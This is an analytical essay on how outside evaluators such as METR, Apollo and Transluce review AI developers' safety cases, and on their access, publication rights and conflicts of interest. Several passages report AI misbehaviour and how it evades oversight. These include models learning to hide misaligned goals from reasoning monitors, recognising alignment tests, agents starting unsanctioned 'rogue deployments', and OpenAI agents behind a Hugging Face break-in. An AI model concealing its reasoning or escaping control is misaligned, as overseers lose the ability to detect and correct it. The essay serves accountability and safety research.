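Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already named in its own paper. The developer deserves credit for publishing so many doubts about its own argument. But it also said that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable. In an established safety case, a risk owner would have had to do both.

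The reviewers each read the case alone first, and between them they noted many of the problems that the later analysis developed. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information before doing anything else. This weakens the complaint that a proper review takes too long for a company racing its competitors. Six people working full time could put in four person-months in about three weeks, although several rounds of questions and answers would add to that.

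The reviewers based their recommendations to developers on what they had lacked. A developer should say which decision the case supports, define the harm, describe the system and where people will use it, name the weakest parts of the argument, and state what would make the case invalid. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should acknowledge that it exists and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. The company should sign the case as author, because it takes responsibility for the release and named employees may find criticism hard to hear. Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, and they should form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's.

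The recommendation about decisions comes first in the paper because the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5. The model card, a short public description of the model, cites the case. But Google DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, and the case might have been research that no decision depended on.

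If Google DeepMind's safety case was research, the review was rather harsh, because the reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. The reviewers themselves say the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also worry that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases, which would be a real loss given how few there are. Still, it was Google DeepMind's responsibility to make clear whether the safety case was research or support for a deployment decision, and it could have done so in one sentence.

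### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Unlike Barrett and colleagues, METR has had a developer that answers its questions. Since 2025 it has reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports. Like safety cases, these reports use evidence to argue that the risk from particular models is low.

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published an internal review and METR's review alongside it.

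METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports the report's conclusion for both models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR mainly disputed the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, which Anthropic took as a sign that a deceptive motive would show up in the model's written reasoning. METR answered that leaving out the motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training never to write down a misaligned goal, much as a person can learn to avoid a topic without planning to each time. METR also thought that the model might recognise alignment tests more easily than Anthropic assumed. It considered both possibilities unlikely to matter for a model as limited as Opus 4.

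METR's most valuable contribution was a follow-up question. It had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including one about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to hide the thoughts and keep the behaviour, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's internal review had not brought this out.

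METR counted 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic fixed others before they were ever listed. The review also relied heavily on what Anthropic told METR. To check for misstatements, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, which is a weak check, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

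METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it objected to more of the argument. Testers inside and outside Anthropic had seen the model misbehave in minor ways that the company's alignment assessment had missed, so METR thought the assessment could have missed other things. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model very probably could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also found little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

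Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its private answers led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report. METR's reasoning was sensible, and someone who had read only the public report could not have reached the same conclusions.

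### A survey of sixteen people

The May review is the most critical of the three. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development to a catastrophic degree. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

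The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. The survey could therefore provide almost no evidence for a claim that a catastrophic risk is very low. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to rule a risk level in or out, and METR doubted, because of its earlier research, that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their own work.

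Five employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Correspondence with METR showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate summary was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR treated this as a significant issue, then removed it from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

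METR had a more fundamental objection that no correction to the survey could resolve. Anthropic was trying to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up research dramatically, and dangerously, even while people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in October and November.

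### Four companies at once

These reviews all start from a document that the developer wrote, so the developer decides what the argument is about. METR tried a different procedure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own evaluations, wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly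 have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The procedure has two advantages over reviewing a risk report. It covers companies rather than individual models, so it includes models that no customer will ever use, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR also chose the question, so a company cannot steer the review away from an awkward subject by leaving it out of a document.

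METR itself says its review was a weak way to hold companies accountable. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and left. METR avoided comparing the four companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little bearing on its conclusions. The resulting account of the industry is credible, but it gives a board member at any one of the companies little reason to act.

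Events soon supported the main finding. The Hugging Face attack was close to a small rogue deployment, although it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had started. OpenAI had taken part in METR's exercise and received a private report, but it still did not act on the early warning signs.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

A week after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, METR published a guide for outsiders who investigate such incidents. METR says it outlines the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require, and how investigators should share their findings. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research a chance to try it.

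The two groups published on 26 August, at most a little over five weeks after OpenAI discovered its role. That is a short time for so large an incident, but OpenAI's request that they look only at 7 to 13 July was the more important limit.

Those seven days cover the agents' second message board and the break-in, which suits an investigation into why the agents behaved as they did. But almost every human decision that mattered came before or after those days, so an investigation into why the company failed to stop the agents would need to look outside them.

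OpenAI disclosed the earlier signs in its own chronology. But an outsider who could have interviewed the on-call team might have learned why the June alert seemed harmless and whether anyone had told the SSC. Those questions bear on internal reform, and any answers so far have come from OpenAI's investigation of itself. METR's findings still reached people with power over OpenAI when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

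### Better documents and different decisions

Reviewers have clearly improved what developers write. For example, Anthropic revised its account of training pressure and gave more detail on how its models differed. It is harder to show that a review has changed what a developer did.

The best candidate for a change in practice is again the question about training pressure. METR recommended that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. If Anthropic took those steps, METR changed how a leading developer trains its models, which matters far more than a revised paragraph. METR called the suggestion promising, but there is little evidence of what Anthropic did next.

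METR published all three of its reviews after the models were already public, so no release depended on them. METR's agreement rested partly on this timing, because in both March and May it drew confidence from the time Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident, and nobody has that evidence before a release. A reviewer judging the same argument before release would have had only the developer's evidence and whatever tests there was time to run, and METR found the developer's evidence on automated research inadequate.

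METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time. Anthropic has therefore never had to choose, in public, between releasing a model and accepting a reviewer's verdict that the risk was too high. Its willingness to correct a report is encouraging, but doesn't show that it would delay a product, which is much harder to do. The clearest example of a stopped release remains GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped after its own researchers raised concerns.

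## What embedded evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator could see a developer's evidence before a model's release and check it against the company's records. But evaluators get only the access they negotiate in their contracts.

The most important terms of an embedded evaluator's contract with a developer are the scope and length of the work, the systems the evaluator can use, the staff it can talk to, the developer's right to redact, and the evaluator's right to publish and to tell readers what the developer withheld.

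### What the terms control

The easiest way for a company to keep a reviewer away from a problem is to set a narrow scope, because the company then never has to refuse a request. OpenAI's seven-day limit on the Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded the early warning signs, so OpenAI did not have to withhold any documents about them.

A short engagement has much the same effect. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on site, then were invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

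Evaluators can learn what a model did from its outputs and monitoring logs. To learn why staff did not act on an alert, they would have to ask the staff or read their messages from that day. If a company shares its logs but not its internal chat, outsiders will learn more about faults in its models than about mistakes by its managers.

A redaction right is the developer's power to remove material from a report before publication. Some redactions are clearly sensible, such as removing the details of an unfixed security hole, but others are harder to judge. One person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

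If the evaluator needs approval to publish, the developer can block a critical report. Even without that veto, the developer can ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody can exploit that and the delay mostly helps the company prepare its response.

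Letting evaluators say what the developer withheld burdens the company little and helps readers a lot. Suppose a developer removes the evidence for an evaluator's main worry from a report. Unless the evaluator can say so, readers can't tell the redacted report from a complete one. With that disclosure, they know that there is a gap and roughly where it is.

A pilot at OpenAI last summer lacked this protection. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted and they could not take their devices off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive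 information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so readers of the summary have to take OpenAI's word that those vulnerabilities are gone.

### From informal pilots to a pledge

Evaluators started with much less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but METR wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access. The post also repeats the caveat that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, would have needed to test the final version of GPT-4 and train it further itself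 before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities.

By November 2025, outside testing was routine enough for OpenAI to publish a general account of it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that third-party assessments "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. These claims are OpenAI's own, so assessors have little room to ask about anything the company has not made a claim about.

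In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale for describing evaluators' access, with three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they receive little other information about it. At the middle level, they also get some access to the model's inner workings and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine the model fully and receive comprehensive information. The scale would make vague phrases like "deep access" easier to compare. But it covers access for testing a model for dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator at the highest level might still have no contact with the on-call team.

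Rights to publish varied even for the same evaluator. In June 2026 METR noted that OpenAI had to approve one of its posts. A month earlier, METR had sent companies a draft of its report on four developers one week before publication, explicitly as notice rather than for approval. METR still removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, sometimes without telling readers. It explained that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

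In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that testing a finished model is not enough, and asks for access equivalent to an employee's.

Amodei had already promised something close to this on 12 September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The pledge is more useful than most because it is specific enough to check, and an evaluator that only tests models would be doing just one of these three jobs.

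### The October negotiations

There was some disagreement over how to turn the pledges into contracts. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. That concern has some basis, since METR now works with both companies.

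METR published its own terms on 14 October. According to CNA, it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For research on unreleased models, Mother Jones quotes METR as also asking that evaluators ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

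Anthropic announced its scheme the next day, with terms that met several of these demands. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open. The two sides had presumably been negotiating for weeks, so the press coverage may not explain the change. The episode suggests that a developer that needs a credible evaluator can be bargained with, and that Anthropic had started from a more restrictive position than its public pledge implied.

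### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, which covers all three jobs in Amodei's pledge. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

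Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that Anthropic would not be able to silence its evaluators. This is accurate for the evaluators' conclusions, but somewhat less so for their evidence.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators read this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic hopes to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding.

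Only METR has these rights so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

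SecureBio is in the first tier, so the specialist in biology has the weakest right to publish, in a field where a mistake could kill a great many people. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Caution is reasonable because a careless report on biological weapons could itself be dangerous, but narrow redactions would deal with that, and Anthropic already accepts them as sufficient for METR. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review, which also gives SecureBio a reason not to displease the company.

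Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding customer data is easy to defend, although it presumably makes misuse by customers harder to study. Withholding the architecture protects Anthropic's most valuable secrets, but safety engineers would count the architecture among the design decisions that a safety case has to justify.

The exclusion for privileged information could be the most important. Companies often run sensitive internal investigations through their lawyers, which makes much of what the lawyers write privileged. If Anthropic handled a serious incident that way, METR could still report the incident from other records but might not see the company's own account of who was at fault. METR could reveal a good deal by reporting how often it ran into this limit.

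The team is also small, and Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says that employee-level access comes with as many documents as an employee gets, so a team of six will spend most of its capacity keeping up and will leave some things unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls it exactly the kind of oversight that people have been asking for.

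Krell is right that if six people find nothing wrong in the parts of the company they had time to examine, this gives fairly little assurance about the rest. But they don't need to read everything to find something important. METR's question about training pressure, for example, did not require an office in the building. People should take METR's findings seriously but should not treat its silence on a topic as evidence that nothing is wrong.

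SE Gyges objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has at its own discretion. More staff would not answer this objection. SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which improved METR's publication rights but gave it no right to decide on training or release. Critics also object that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

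The company made its pledge publicly, though, so if it removed METR, investors, journalists and rivals would all ask what the evaluators had found. That makes outright expulsion unlikely. A company could more easily let the arrangement shrink by replying slowly or declining to enlarge the team as its models improve.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The contracts that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower and differ a good deal from one another. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, three days before California sued, so at least this agreement does not look like a reaction to the lawsuit.

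Apollo has the longest engagement with a stated length. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
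2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will see the relevant code, the relevant data, the results of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and versions of the model from partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These are good choices, because a safety case for training or internal use depends on something like all four.

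OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is worth having, but whether OpenAI has kept it depends on the company's reason for withholding something. Almost any detail of how OpenAI trains a model could count as intellectual property, so Apollo would struggle to show that the company had another reason for withholding a particular detail.

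Apollo can talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest candidates. It cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the on-call team has learned to dismiss a certain kind of alert. If Apollo can show this from monitoring records, it can publish the finding. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to something embarrassing about the company. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

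Attestation has some merit, because a single employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But the rule puts most of the burden on the evidence that is hardest to find in records, namely what people knew and why they did nothing. The right to report a refusal helps, since a report listing several refusals would be fairly damaging.

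Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited reasoning. It can also review transcripts of earlier runs and documentation for safety cases. OpenAI approves each member of the team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

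Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found warning signs in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could not tell the public.

Transluce could tell the SSC, however. The committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. This is probably the best term in any of OpenAI's four contracts, because a committee that can halt a release will have an outsider's findings in writing.

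METR's contract with OpenAI is much narrower than its contract with Anthropic. It covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine its model versions, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

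Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. This may well make models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to independent assessment, and it is odd to list the two together.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed; METR can question redactions publicly |
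| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on subversion | Agreed models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with redactions and the attestation rule; Apollo can explain the limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models; Transluce can report refusals |
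| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI's scheme does not give evaluators employee-like access, and Transluce says so explicitly about its own pilot. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That description is accurate, but it describes less access than Altman promised in September.

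Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first job on Amodei's list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to quietly walk back.

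Mother Jones argues that the assessments are not truly independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contracts largely support its description.

In one of OpenAI's replies, Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, says that assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of Apollo's contract, because someone who wants to know whether training rewarded deception will learn more from the training data than from Slack. But the defence does not work for questions about the company, such as whether staff act on alerts.

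The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to meet employees not on the list, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The point about standards is weak. No binding standard exists, but METR had published its terms a month earlier, and Anthropic had already agreed to broader terms. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Most importantly, Altman himself had set a standard by promising employee-like access.

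The claim that access will deepen has more support. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce had both won the right to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also contains protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These could ease the fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, which is one reason for keeping access narrow.

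The next contract with Transluce will be a good test of what embedded evaluators may see. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce access to more models and to information on how evaluation results inform release decisions, but they have not settled the details. If the final contract includes access to that information, Transluce could check whether a bad result on an alignment evaluation has ever delayed a release. The first pilot will not answer this question. It runs for six weeks from early December, so its results are unlikely to appear before mid-January.

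## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Transluce and OpenAI will probably negotiate the terms of that follow-up while Transluce is writing up its first pilot. Transluce therefore needs OpenAI's goodwill while it decides how harshly to judge OpenAI's evaluations. This may well not affect its researchers' judgment, but readers of the findings cannot tell whether it did.

### Dependence without fraud

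A company that chooses its own reviewer can get favourable reviews from honest people. Suppose three evaluators study the same evidence about a model and put the chance of a serious undetected problem at 2%, 5% and 12%. If the company hires the one who says 2%, the public gets an honest report that is more reassuring than expert opinion as a whole. The company can learn who tends to be lenient from the evaluators' earlier reports, so it never has to ask anyone to change a word.

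A reviewer who wants another contract has a reason to soften borderline findings, which are common in a field without settled standards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, that the need for access can have a similar effect. Reviewers need good relations with a developer to see its next model, so they may feel pressure to hold back criticism even if they take no money.

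Assessors can also have personal ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, and that one who hopes to work there later has a reason to stay on good terms. But banning all such ties would exclude much of the available talent. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

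### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants that had the potential to pollute heavily had to hire and pay their own auditors and send the state regulator a yearly audit. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

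Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
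2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

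The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. They tended to put the false readings just below the limit, where the regulator was presumably less likely to question them.

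The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This detail matters most for AI because it means the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

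Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate is somewhat fragile. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

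The reductions came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

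Every plant under the new system got all four parts, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor who faced no re-checks could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers.

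In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a plant. Its new guidelines also require double-checking the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants now pay for their own audits again, but they can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee, which is fixed. The experiment did not test this version. If it works, the power to choose the reviewer matters more than the source of the fee.

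The comparison between AI reviews and pollution audits has limits. A second team can re-measure the dust from a boiler or repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, but nobody can re-measure a judgement that a risk is "very low". Better incentives would probably make AI reviews more truthful, but developers would have less reason to change their behaviour in response than the plants in Gujarat did, because the regulator there could cut off a plant's electricity.

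### Enron's auditor and Boeing's engineers

Gujarat's auditors depended on the fee for the audit itself. Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, also earned millions from consulting for the company. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to offend a lucrative client. Enron collapsed in 2001. A neutral fund that paid only for the audit would not have solved this problem, because Andersen could still have lost the consulting work.

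Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also created a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a rule that companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt one. Companies still hire their own auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone else did the hiring.

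The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates its checks to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. In October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed down the noses of two of the aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The employees who checked the design on the regulator's behalf depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. The regulator did not fully understand how powerful the software had become, and by delegating so much it had lost some of the knowledge it needed to check Boeing's work.

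The White House accord carries a similar risk. If the government leaves the review of AI models to evaluators that the companies choose, and does not keep enough expertise of its own, it will not be able to tell a good review from a poor one.

### How AI evaluators support themselves

METR has done a lot to avoid depending financially on developers. Its funding comes from donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading developers. It also did not charge OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026).

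In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison exaggerates METR's growth, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17 million from one philanthropic initiative. That is more than its total contributions for the year, so some of the money must have counted towards other years. Still, METR can pay its staff without money from any developer.

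METR cannot buy access to unreleased models. Developers provide it, along with what METR calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that they normally charge for by the amount of text. METR uses these tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It has disclosed, as NPR reported, that free use and work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Its high threshold for contesting redactions suggests that this incentive has had some effect.

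With $71 million in commitments, METR could presumably start paying for much of its computing, which would remove one dependence fairly cheaply. Its dependence on access to models is harder to remove. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese models that anyone can download. METR is therefore most able to work independently when a developer has already released its model for download.

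METR's staff also have personal ties to developers. They share a research centre with some AI company employees, and a few people on one METR project had close personal relationships with company staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. But she told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so a former employee will not necessarily be lenient.

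Donors can also influence a reviewer. An evaluator that relies on donations from people who worry about AI has some incentive to find danger. METR has shown little sign of this in its reviews of Anthropic, in which it has agreed that the risk was very low.

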